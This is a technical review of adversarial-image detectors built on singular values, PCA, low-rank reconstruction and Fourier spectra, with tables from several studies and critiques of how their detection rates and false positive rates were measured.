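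Kumar tried FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack, which carries over part of the direction from its earlier steps. About 10% of clean test images were flagged on each dataset, as intended. The detection rates were:

| ε | MNIST, all attacks | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
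| 0.3 | 100% | 81% | 79% | 78% |

The reported CIFAR-10 detection rates fall as ε grows, although a larger perturbation should add more energy to the tail and be easier to detect. Kumar does not explain why. The test passes about 90% of clean images, and one would expect that share to fall as the perturbation grows, so the CIFAR-10 figures look more like pass rates than detection rates. However, Kumar describes them as detection rates, and the MNIST figures make sense only if they are. The CIFAR-10 results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

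The test failed against FGSM with ε = 0.0001. Kumar expected this, because the method assumes that ‖E‖ is at least 1% of the image's largest singular value. In a mid-grey 32 × 32 channel, the largest singular value is 16, so ‖E‖ would have to be at least 0.16. A pattern of random signs reaches that norm only when ε is about 0.014, and a chequerboard when ε is 0.005.

This failure matters little in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so an ordinary image file could not store it. (Kumar measures ε after preprocessing, so the conversion may differ between datasets.) Kumar also tested no minimum-norm attack, which is a more serious gap. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.55, more than three times the average norm of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations.

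### Do blank rows explain the perfect score?

MNIST's black borders may also help Kumar's test, but for a different reason. A matrix cannot have more non-zero singular values than it has non-zero rows or columns. If a digit occupies only 20 of the 28 rows, at least eight of the image's singular values are exactly zero. If a narrow 1 occupies five columns, at least 23 are zero. An attack that adds faint grey to the blank rows and columns can make all of these zero values positive.

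Kumar's thresholds point to the same explanation. One MNIST training digit in 20 has a tail energy at or below the lower threshold of 8.27 × 10⁻¹⁶. The square root of that threshold is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly what single-precision arithmetic gives for a singular value that is really zero. The lower threshold for CIFAR-10 is 3.65 × 10⁻⁵, about 44 billion times as high.

The upper threshold alone does not explain why MNIST is easier. For MNIST it is 0.0027, so many digits do have some energy in their tails. A perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by 0.01 has an energy of 0.078, and it would need to put only about 3.5% of that into an empty tail to cross the threshold. For CIFAR-10, where the upper threshold is 0.008, the same calculation gives an even smaller share, 2.6%.

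Blank rows and columns could explain much of MNIST's perfect score, though this is a reasonable inference, not an established result. Where a blank row crosses a blank column, a changed pixel shares neither its row nor its column with the digit, so its energy goes mostly into singular values that were zero. Kumar did not run the obvious check of repeating the attacks while keeping those rows and columns black, which would keep those singular values at zero.

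Dataset PCA detects changes in pixels that are black in nearly every digit, while the SVD detects changes in rows or columns that are blank in one particular digit, even where other digits have ink. An attacker who leaves only the shared border unchanged could therefore evade dataset PCA but still trigger the SVD detector.

### Which rotations leave singular values unchanged?

Kumar also argues that rotating an adversarial image does not hide it from the test, because rotation leaves singular values unchanged. Pauling and colleagues likewise list "rotation invariance" among the properties of singular values. This holds for rotation in the algebraic sense, which multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix on either side, but not for turning a picture by an arbitrary angle.

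Rotating an image can change its singular values. An image of a horizontal line has rank one, with a single large singular value, because all the line's pixels lie in one row. Turned by 45 degrees, the line becomes a diagonal, with many small, equal singular values. Software that rotates photographs also blends neighbouring pixels, which changes the singular values further.

Flips and quarter turns preserve the singular values, and so does any reordering of the rows or columns. Randomly shuffling a photograph's rows makes it unrecognisable but leaves its tail energy unchanged. Kumar's score therefore contains no information about whether neighbouring rows look alike, as they usually do in real photographs.

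### Tensor versions

A colour image is a three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor, and several researchers have extended the SVD to tensors. Ong and colleagues use one extension, the tensor-train decomposition, to detect adversarial images. This decomposition lays the tensor out as a matrix and applies the SVD, then rearranges what is left into another matrix and applies the SVD again.

To handle closely spaced singular values, the detector also sorts them into bins, adds up the values in each bin and averages their singular vectors, which leaves a few well-separated patterns. It then rebuilds the image from these patterns and flags the original if its L2 distance from the rebuilt version exceeds 1,000. An image with more fine roughness should differ more from its rebuilt version.

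Ong and colleagues report detection rates from 93.2% (for DeepFool) to 99.7% (for attacks including the L∞ version of FGSM) on photographs 299 pixels square. But they calculated these rates using only the 337 of their 1,000 photographs whose distances were below the threshold of 1,000 before any attack, so no clean image in that group could be a false positive. On the full set, the same threshold would have flagged the other 663 clean photographs, a false positive rate of about 66%.

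The attacks were also strong. Ong and colleagues amplified the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations after the label had changed. In the detection test, the L2 norm of the perturbations was about 4% to 7% of the image's. For an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, this changes a typical pixel by roughly five to nine steps out of 255.

Another of their measurements shows why one threshold is hard to set for all photographs. They fitted a slope to the decline of the 5th to 25th largest singular values, where a flatter slope means a rougher image. Clean photographs had an average slope of −0.072, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Attacks that spread their changes over the whole image flattened the average to between −0.069 and −0.066. Every shift was in the expected direction, but none exceeded a third of the standard deviation among clean photographs.

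Other tensor methods clean images without trying to detect attacks. *TensorShield* (2020) stacks a batch of images into one tensor, rebuilds it at low rank and passes the rebuilt images to the classifier. *Robust Adversarial Defense by Tensor Factorization* (2023) first cuts each image into patches and then does much the same.

### Tail energy inside the network

*Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Rezaei, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, applies the idea to a network's hidden layers. It takes the SVD of a layer's weights, so the directions are the same for every image. The score is the energy of the layer's activity along the 100 directions with the smallest singular values.

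Rezaei tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with the four types of attack that make up AutoAttack. The results for a 70-layer network, using the score from layer 18, were:

| Attack | AUROC | Attack success, no detector | Attack success, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, any wrong label | 91.1% | 100% | 75.4% |
| PGD, chosen wrong label | 99.0% | 100% | 14.0% |
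| FAB | 56.4% | 99.98% | 97.7% |
| Square Attack | 52.8% | 99.7% | 97.8% |

The score worked well against one version of PGD and barely at all against FAB and Square Attack. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so its near-chance AUROC fits the pattern on CIFAR-10, where smaller perturbations were harder to detect. When the threshold was set to flag only 2% of clean images, three-quarters of the attacks still succeeded, even with an AUROC of 91.1%. The choice of layer may also inflate the PGD results, since Rezaei picked layer 18 because it separated those attacks best.

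One control suggests that the tail is special. Rezaei repeated the measurement with random sets of 100 directions, and in several middle layers the tail separated PGD images from clean ones better than most of these sets did. But the signal largely disappeared in a network trained to resist attacks, where the clean and adversarial scores overlapped heavily in every layer examined.

Rezaei also tried sending suspicious images to the attack-resistant network instead of rejecting them. This test used a smaller, 28-layer pair of networks, with the threshold set so that accuracy on clean images matched that of the resistant network alone. The success rate of the first PGD attack fell from 39.2% to 26.9%, but that of FAB rose from 60.8% to 74.8% because most FAB images were not flagged as suspicious.

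All of these detectors reduce the smallest components to coefficients, an energy or a distance. No published detector appears to rebuild the high-rank part as a picture and give it to a classifier trained to recognise tampering. Cheng and colleagues come closest, but their 32 coefficients are for components of the dataset, not of the image's own SVD. Researchers have trained networks on high-rank parts, but to recognise objects, as the next section describes. A detector trained on the rebuilt pictures could use the position and arrangement of the weak patterns, which Kumar's tail energy discards.

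## Can rebuilding the image from its largest singular values expose an attack?

The detectors in the previous section measure an image's weak components. Another approach rebuilds the image without those components and checks whether the classifier still gives it the same label. This works very well against attacks that only just change the label, but much less well against most others.

### Comparing two predictions

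The idea began with simpler edits than low-rank reconstruction. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a classifier on each image and on simplified copies of it. They made the copies by rounding colours to fewer levels, by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window, or by averaging similar patches. Their score for a copy is

‖g(x) − g(x_s)‖₁

where g(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the original, g(x_s) is the list for the copy, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If the original gets "truck" 0.9 and "airplane" 0.1, and the copy gets "truck" 0.2 and "airplane" 0.8, the score is 1.4. The maximum is 2. The detector takes the highest score among several copies and flags the image if it exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that at most 5% of clean training images would exceed it.

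For this to work, the simplification has to undo the attack on adversarial images and leave the predictions on clean ones alone. Xu and colleagues tested both conditions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Median smoothing with a 2 × 2 window lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs from 69.7% to 65.4%. Its effect on adversarial images depended on the attack:

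| Attack | L2 size | Average confidence | Correct label after smoothing | Detected using three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.01 | 64% | 22% | 43% |
| Basic iterative method | 1.41 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 0.73 | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, next label in the list | 0.67 | 76% | 81% | 92% |
| Carlini–Wagner, least likely label | 1.03 | 76% | 84% | 100% |

The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD. These rates are rough, because Xu and colleagues made only 100 adversarial images per attack and measured detection on half of them.

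Detectors that measure weak components do best against large perturbations. With rebuilding, the minimum-norm attacks, which had the smallest perturbations, were the easiest to detect, and FGSM, which had the largest, was the hardest. Smoothing can remove most of a small perturbation but leaves more of a large one behind. Rebuilding the image and measuring its weak components may therefore complement each other.

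### The (k, p) point

*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* replaces the fixed simplification with a series of increasingly severe ones:

1. Join the colour channels into one matrix X and find its principal components by single-image PCA.
2. Classify the full image and note the label.
3. Remove the weakest remaining component, rebuild the image and classify it again.
4. Repeat until the label changes. Record k, the smallest number of components reached with the original label still on top, and p, the probability of that label at k.

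The image rebuilt from k components is

X_k = M + (X − M)W_kW_kᵀ

where every row of M is the mean row of the image, and the columns of W_k are the first k components. Multiplying by W_k reduces each row of pixels to k coefficients, and multiplying by W_kᵀ turns these back into pixels.

The detector relies on adversarial labels needing more components than clean ones. The following numbers are invented to show how the search works on a photograph of a truck and an adversarial version of it:

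| Components kept | Clean photograph | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| All 224 | truck, 0.93 | airplane, 0.52 |
| 151 | truck, 0.92 | airplane, 0.48 |
| 150 | truck, 0.92 | truck, 0.49 |
| 41 | truck, 0.34 | |
| 40 | bus, 0.35 | |

The adversarial image keeps its label, "airplane", down to 151 components and loses it at 150, when 74 have been removed, so its (k, p) point is (151, 0.48). The clean photograph keeps its label, "truck", down to 41 components, when 183 have been removed, so its point is (41, 0.34). The detector doesn't require the correct label, only how many components can be removed before each image's label changes.

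Because the search stops at the first label change, even a brief change can distort its result. If the clean photograph's label changed at 180 components and changed back at 179, the search would stop at 180 and record k = 181, which would make the photograph look adversarial. The search can also require running the classifier more than 200 times for one image.

The experiment used three networks trained on ImageNet and three attacks (Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA). For each of the nine network-attack pairs, the researchers collected the points of 100 adversarial images and 128 clean images that the network had classified correctly. They then trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules and gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Unlike Kumar's test, this detector must be trained on adversarial images.

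The detector's accuracy was 94.81% within a network–attack pair and 93.36% across pairs. Calling every image clean would have been right 56% of the time. The 94.81% figure means about 12 errors on 228 images, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 12 images were adversarial, to 9%, if all were clean.

The small loss across pairs suggests that the detector did not depend much on the particular network or attack. But all three attacks are designed to change the image as little as possible. The experiment did not test fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, or attacks set to produce high confidence in the wrong label.

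### The replication

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with more attacks and called the original results "highly optimistic". They used the ResNet-18 network and 500 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, training their detectors on 400 and testing them on the other 100.

Their method differs slightly from the one above. Their formula does not subtract the mean row, so it is a truncated SVD of the joined-up image. Their search also records the first k at which a new label appears, along with p, the network's output for that label. This k differs by only one from the one above, but p describes a different label.

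The results for their simplest detector, logistic regression, were:

| Attack | ε | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.03 | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | | 96.5% | 99.0% |

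With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner result confirms the original finding, and it also held on a second network, VGG-11, where test accuracy was 98.5%. The other attacks were much harder to detect. A small neural network raised the test accuracy for PGD at ε = 0.05 to 77.0%, but improved the other results by no more than 6.5 percentage points.

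Even these figures may be too high. In three rows, the test accuracy is more than 11 points above the training accuracy, which is unlikely to happen by chance even with so few test images. A logistic regression on two numbers can hardly overfit 400 photographs, so the training accuracies may be the better guide. The training accuracy for DeepFool is about 72%, far below the original result for a set of attacks that included it. Gupte and colleagues could not trace the cause of this gap because the original paper did not give its attack settings.

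### Why Carlini–Wagner images revert

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The label changes only when a rival's logit overtakes the leader's. Suppose an edit changes the logits by the amounts in a list Δ. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that the label can change only if

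lead ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

where the lead is the gap between the top two logits before the edit. This holds for any classifier and any edit, including truncation. If the wrong label leads by 0.1, lowering its logit by 0.05 and raising its rival's by 0.05 is enough to produce a tie. A clean image with a lead of 6 needs changes 60 times as large.

At its lowest setting, the Carlini–Wagner attack stops when the wrong label is barely ahead, so almost any edit that loses detail may reverse it. When Gupte and colleagues plotted the logits, they saw that the attack had mostly lowered the correct label's logit and raised one other label's logit just above it, whereas FGSM had changed many logits at once.

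They also checked which label appeared first as they removed components. For Carlini–Wagner images on ResNet-18, it was the correct one every time. But choosing the second-ranked label for the full image was right 96.4% of the time, so the classifier's output already contained most of the information needed to recover the label, although truncation added some. On VGG-11 the gap was larger, with 83.4% correct after truncation against 71.6% for the second-ranked label.

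The second-ranked label also helps explain the DeepFool results. A minimum-norm attack should normally leave the correct label in second place, but DeepFool did so in at most 8.8% of cases. It had probably pushed the images well past the nearest decision boundary, which would make the attack harder to reverse.

A small lead is only part of the explanation, however. Xu and colleagues adjusted their attacks to produce confident mistakes. Their Carlini–Wagner images on ImageNet had an average confidence of 76%, about the same as clean photographs, yet smoothing restored the correct label in more than 80% of them. On CIFAR-10 the average confidence was about 98%, and smoothing restored at least 83%. To overturn such large leads, smoothing must have changed the logits a lot. Adversarial images therefore seem to be unusually sensitive to simplification as well as close to a boundary.

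*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) shows that stronger settings of existing attacks readily evade the feature-squeezing detector with little visible distortion. Low-rank reconstruction is also only a partial defense against fixed-budget attacks. In *TensorShield*, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 11% to about 50%, so roughly half the images were still misclassified.

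These results do not show whether singular values matter here. Median smoothing and colour rounding, which do not use them, also detected most Carlini–Wagner images. A fair comparison would apply truncation, blurring and random noise to the same images, with strengths set so that each changes the classifier's label on the same number of clean images. Neither (k, p) study included such a comparison.

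### How much does confidence explain?

Both k and p partly reflect the classifier's confidence. If the top label has a large lead, changing it usually takes more truncation, which lowers k. When the label changes, the top two labels are usually almost tied, so p is rarely far above 0.5. A p near 0.5 means that two labels hold nearly all the probability, as with many Carlini–Wagner images, while a low p means that the probability is spread over many labels.

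The classifier's confidence on the full image might therefore help detect attacks without any truncation. *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (2021) describes a detector that uses only the classifier's output scores, and reports promising results. The (k, p) experiments needed such a baseline, trained on the same images, to show how much truncation improves detection.

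Kalita and Singh did compare stability with confidence, using other edits. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of edits that leave the label unchanged with the average change in confidence. They tested it on PGD attacks against 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The last column below is the AUROC from reversing their confidence test, so that it treats high confidence as suspicious:

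| ε | Low consistency | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% | 37% | 63% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 73% | 2% | 98% |

PGD keeps increasing the classifier's error after the label has changed, so the classifier is often more confident on an attacked image than on a clean one. Kalita and Singh treat only low confidence as a warning sign, which leads them to conclude that consistency works better than confidence under attack. If high confidence is treated as the warning sign instead, consistency works better only at the smallest attack budget.

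High confidence would not be a reliable sign of an attack in general, because an attacker can stop before the classifier becomes highly confident. For example, it would miss Carlini–Wagner images in which the wrong class only narrowly outscores the others. But a detector trained on (k, p) points could learn to use either unusually low or unusually high confidence, depending on the attacks in its training set.

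Of the scores Kalita and Singh tested against PGD, the best at the two smaller budgets measures how much editing an image changes its representation in the network's last layer before the logits. Its AUROC was between 89% and 94% at all three budgets. This supports the idea that adversarial images are unusually sensitive to edits, and suggests that checking only the label discards useful information.

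### Clean images that the classifier gets wrong

The original experiment used only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. One ResNet-50 that Jere and colleagues trained for *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* was 78.35% accurate on ImageNet, so leaving out its mistakes would exclude more than a fifth of clean images.

Among clean images, those the network misclassifies are the most likely to look adversarial. Like an adversarial label, a wrong label on a clean image often scores only slightly higher than the next label, so a mild edit can change it. Kalita and Singh tested networks with a newly trained final layer and found that incorrect predictions on clean images were usually less stable than correct ones. The consistency score separated the two with an AUROC of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on STL-10, another set of small photographs.

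A flag on such an image would not be evidence of tampering and would raise the false positive rate, though a user might still welcome it because the image's label is wrong. The 94.81% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often the (k, p) detector would raise a false alarm on unfiltered photographs.

On clean images, confidence also predicted mistakes better. Its AUROC was 88% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on STL-10, and it needs one run of the classifier instead of seven. Kalita and Singh grouped clean images by their lead and found that, within a group, the distance the logits moved barely predicted mistakes (AUROC 51.5%). Extra runs of the classifier seem worthwhile only where confidence may be misleading, as it is under attack.

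### Changing components at random

PERT, the detector in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020), keeps the weakest components from a PCA of the dataset but randomly changes the image's coefficients on them. It then rebuilds the image and raises an alarm if the label changes. The reasoning is that an image whose label stays the same is probably not near a decision boundary, and so is probably not adversarial. An attack that moves the image well past the boundary would undermine that reasoning.

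In another variant, described in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina multiply a network layer's activity by a random matrix to compress it into a shorter list of numbers. They compress the average activity for each class in the same way and find the class closest to the image. After repeating this with many random matrices, they flag the image if too few of the results agree on one class.

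This detector learns only from clean images, and its AUROC was between 92% and 98% against attacks that included FGSM and PGD. Its results show that a consistency test can work with randomly chosen directions, although these are directions in the network's activity, not the image. Drenkow and colleagues also left out clean images that the network misclassified, so the same doubt about false alarms applies.

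### Why clean labels survive truncation

All the low-rank versions depend on a network's predictions for clean images staying the same when many components are removed. Jere and colleagues tested this by rebuilding 1,000 ImageNet photographs at every possible rank, keeping the same number of singular values in each colour channel, and measuring a network's accuracy at each rank.

For networks with ordinary training, accuracy rose sharply between ranks 50 and 100 and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10, where images have at most 32 singular values per channel, it levelled off near rank 15. In both cases, more than half of the possible singular values made little difference to accuracy. A detector can therefore remove many of the smallest singular values without changing most clean predictions, and fragile adversarial labels could change before clean ones do.

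These ranks do not translate directly into values of k for the (k, p) detector, because that detector joins the colour channels. Accuracy can also stay level even though individual labels change, if some predictions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The relevant curve for a detector would show how often the truncated image gets the same label as the full one.

Networks with adversarial training, which learn from correctly labelled adversarial images, were less accurate than ordinary ones on full images but much more accurate at low ranks, by over 20 percentage points at some ranks on both datasets. On a rank-10 version of one photograph, a network with adversarial training made better predictions than an ordinary one. Networks with adversarial training also did not depend in the same way on ranks 50 to 100.

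A (k, p) detector would therefore probably need retraining for each kind of network. Clean images should have lower values of k on an adversarially trained network, which could make attacks easier to separate. But an attack that fools such a network may have to change stronger patterns, and the network would then keep giving the attack's label after more singular values are removed. The experiments behind the (k, p) point did not include adversarially trained networks.

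### Training on one part of the image

Truncation shows which components a trained network uses, but not what a network could learn from each part alone. Jere and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with their largest singular values removed, and tested them on full images:

| Largest singular values removed | Accuracy on full images |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.71% |
| 3 | 28.02% |
| 5 | 13.54% |
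| 10 | 11.19% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. When two or three singular values are removed, what remains of an image is hard for people to interpret, but the networks still learned something from it that helped them recognise ordinary images. When ten were removed, they learned almost nothing that helped.

These figures probably understate how much information the high-rank part contains. The networks never saw strong patterns during training, but every test image had them, and that mismatch alone could cause mistakes. Testing the networks on high-rank parts as well would show whether the mistakes come from the mismatch or from a lack of information in those parts.

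The opposite experiment trained networks on low-rank images. Jere and colleagues then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, aiming for a chosen wrong label:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 95.21% | 99.93% | 78.35% | 95.87% |
| Rank 100 | | | 73.99% | 81.81% |
| Rank 50 | | | 70.16% | 73.99% |
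| Rank 30 | | | 69.07% | 73.19% |
| Rank 20 | 95.41% | 99.70% | | |
| Rank 10 | 94.90% | 99.43% | | |
| Rank 5 | 91.54% | 99.27% | | |

On CIFAR-10, rank-20 images were as good for training as full images, but training on low-rank images gave almost no protection against attacks. Even networks trained on rank-5 images gave the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time. Removing the components with the smallest singular values from the training images does not make a network insensitive to them, and the attacker could still change every component of the test images.

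Low-rank training helped somewhat on ImageNet, but it lowered accuracy by between four and nine points. The fall in attack success also overstates the benefit, because an attack that fails to produce its chosen label may still produce another wrong one. Jere and colleagues report a separate "recovery rate", presumably the share of attacked images that kept their correct label, which never rose above 8.57%.

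## Is high rank the same as high frequency, and how well do Fourier detectors work?

The detectors described so far take their patterns from the image itself or from a set of training images, while Fourier detectors use a fixed set of waves. The high-rank part of a photograph is not the same as its high-frequency part, even though it tends to look like fine texture. This difference affects which attacks each kind of detector can catch.

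### Splitting an image into waves

For a greyscale image X with N rows and N columns, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes one number for each pair of whole-number frequencies (a, b):

F(a, b) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(am + bn)/N)

The sum runs over every pixel, with *m* as the row and *n* as the column. Each result, called a Fourier coefficient, measures how much of one wave the image contains. That wave goes through *a* cycles from top to bottom and *b* cycles from left to right. *F*(0, 0) is the sum of all the pixel values.

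No wave can have more than N/2 cycles along an axis of N pixels, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Higher indices repeat the coarser waves in the opposite direction, so index 31 in a 32-pixel image stands for a wave with one cycle. Researchers usually display the grid with the low frequencies moved to the centre and the finest waves in the corners, as in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025).

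Each coefficient is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude measures the strength of the wave, and the phase determines where its crests fall. For example, a coefficient of 3 + 4i has a magnitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. Sliding the image sideways, with the pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, changes only the phases.

The four-pixel image from the first section, with 0.9 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.7 and 0.9 in the bottom row, has F(0, 0) = 3.2 and F(1, 1) = 0.4. Its other two coefficients are zero. Dividing by N = 2 gives 1.6 and 0.2, which are also the image's singular values. The two methods match here because the SVD's patterns, uniform grey and a chequerboard, are both Fourier waves. For an image with one white pixel and three black ones, the SVD uses a single pattern, but all four Fourier coefficients equal 1.

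Detectors also use two related transforms. *Feature-Filter* (2021) uses the discrete cosine transform to remove weak features from an image. This transform has only real coefficients and concentrates most of a photograph's energy in a few low frequencies. *Trans-defense* (2025) uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a small coarse copy and three sets of fine detail, so it also records where the detail is.

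### From frequency to rank, and back

Suppose we keep only the coefficients for k vertical frequencies and k horizontal ones, and set the rest to zero. The rebuilt image has rank at most k. The proof starts from the fact that every Fourier wave is a column multiplied by a row:

e^(2πi(am + bn)/N) = e^(2πiam/N) · e^(2πibn/N)

Waves with the same vertical frequency a have the same column, so their rows can be added into one. The rebuilt image is then a sum of k terms, one for each vertical frequency, and each term is a column times a row. Each term has rank one or zero, so the image has rank at most k.

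Jere and colleagues give this bound in an appendix. Their proof applies the transform to only one side of the matrix, but the bound also holds for the full two-sided transform. It holds for any k × k block, including one of only the finest waves, so a low-rank image isn't necessarily coarse.

An image with a rank above k must therefore contain some waves outside the coarsest k × k block, though these finer waves may be very faint.

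A high-frequency image need not have high rank. In a chequerboard of +1 and −1, the pixel in row m and column n equals (−1)^m × (−1)^n. The chequerboard is therefore a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, even though it has the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent.

Any other single wave has rank at most two. With p standing for the part of the angle that depends on the row and q for the part that depends on the column,

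cos(p + q) = cos p · cos q − sin p · sin q

and each product on the right has rank one. The same limit follows from counting coefficients. As *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) explains, the coefficients of a real image come in matched pairs, so a single visible wave uses at most two of them.

A clean diagonal edge does the opposite. Take a 224 × 224 image that is white on and below the diagonal and black above it. This is a triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal, so it has full rank, 224. There is an exact formula for its singular values,

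σⱼ = 1 / (2 sin((2j − 1)π / (4n + 2)))

with n = 224. They fall from about 143 to 0.5. If the tail starts at 1% of the largest value, the rule behind Kumar's test, it begins at the 52nd singular value and has an energy of about 96. An attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 has an energy of only 49.4.

If the edge is upright instead, the rank drops to one and the tail is empty, although the edge is just as sharp and still contains fine waves. A photograph of a staircase or a sloping roof could therefore have a much fuller tail than one of a wall with vertical boards, even if neither has been tampered with.

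### Fixed patterns and fitted patterns

The Fourier coefficients of an adversarial image are the clean image's coefficients plus those of the perturbation. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, treat this additivity as a requirement for a good detector, because a perturbation then makes the same contribution to any image. The SVD fails this requirement because it computes new patterns for each image. Fourier magnitudes meet it only partly, because a wave in the perturbation can strengthen or weaken the same wave in the photograph, depending on their phases.

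The SVD has the different advantage of leaving less of a clean photograph in the background a detector has to work against. An image rebuilt from a k × k Fourier block has rank at most k, so by the Eckart–Young theorem it can't be closer to the original than the image rebuilt from the first k singular values. The SVD's residual on a clean photograph is therefore never larger than the Fourier block's, and is usually smaller.

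But the SVD's patterns can also adapt to the attack. The earlier chequerboard on a mid-grey image, for example, became the second singular pattern. In the Fourier spectrum, the same attack (ε = 8/255) raises one coefficient, at the finest frequency, from 0 to about 1,574. A perturbation of the same size with random signs spreads over the whole spectrum and typically gives each coefficient a magnitude of about 7.

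Fourier coefficients also depend on the order of the rows. Shuffling a photograph's rows doesn't change Kumar's score, but it adds many high vertical frequencies to the Fourier spectrum.

### SpectralDefense

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) presents detectors that use either the magnitudes or the phases of an image's Fourier coefficients. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, that gives 3,072 numbers. The classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack.

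They attacked a VGG-16 network with five methods, using ε = 0.03 for FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method. They kept an attacked image only if the network had classified the clean original correctly and the attack had succeeded, and they paired it with that original. This gave about 8,000 pairs on CIFAR-10, and they held back a fifth for testing.

A second version applies the transform to feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that a network's internal layers produce. It needs access to the network, while the first version needs only the image. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

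| Attack | Image magnitudes | Feature-map magnitudes | Feature-map phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | 60.6% | 80.3% | 92.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.1% | 77.7% | 93.3% |

Like the detectors that measure weak components, the image detector works well on fixed-budget attacks and barely works on minimum-norm ones. The phases of the image itself were useless for detection, with rates between 50.5% and 52.8%.

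The image detector also worked on new attacks that were similar to the one it was trained on. Trained on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 97.3% on the basic iterative method and 97.5% on PGD. The feature-map detectors were less consistent. When Harder and colleagues trained them on Carlini–Wagner images and tested them on DeepFool, the phase version reached 90.9%, but the magnitude version scored 33.1%, which means it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. They did not report tests across these two groups of attacks, such as training on PGD and testing on DeepFool.

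### Is it really frequency?

Two of the SpectralDefense results should be interpreted differently from how the paper interprets them. In the first, Harder and colleagues divided the spectrum, with frequencies numbered from 0 to 32, into four bands and trained a detector on each. Against the basic iterative method, the detectors for the two middle bands had AUROCs of 98.0% and 98.5%, while those for the outer two had only 53.8% and 59.0%. Harder and colleagues concluded that the middle frequencies matter most for detecting attacks.

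But a 32-pixel image has no wave with more than 16 cycles along an axis. If the numbers are the raw indices of the transform, the last band repeats the coarse waves of the first, and the two middle bands both contain the finest waves. The scores within each pair of bands match closely, which fits this explanation. The experiment would then show that the attack can be detected from fine waves.

The second result is that feature maps worked well against DeepFool. The last group of layers that Harder and colleagues tested gave the best AUROC, 94.8% with magnitudes, compared with 62.1% for the input image and first layer. That group has 9,216 features, which matches maps of 2 × 2 pixels or smaller. On a 2 × 2 map, the Fourier transform only adds and subtracts four numbers, so the magnitudes are the absolute values of the results and the phases record only their signs.

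Such a small map has hardly any spatial frequency to measure, so the detector is probably using the network's unusual response to the attack. Training the same classifier on the untransformed feature maps would show whether the Fourier transform helps. The Mahalanobis detector also uses internal activity, measuring how far it lies from the average for each class. It did worse than the phase version against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 84.6%, but better than either Fourier version on CIFAR-100, with 95.3% compared to 91.0% and 84.4%.

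### The AutoAttack results

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) simplified the method by dropping the phases. It reported that the image detector caught 100% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet, at ε = 8/255. These rates don't measure how often the detector flagged clean images.

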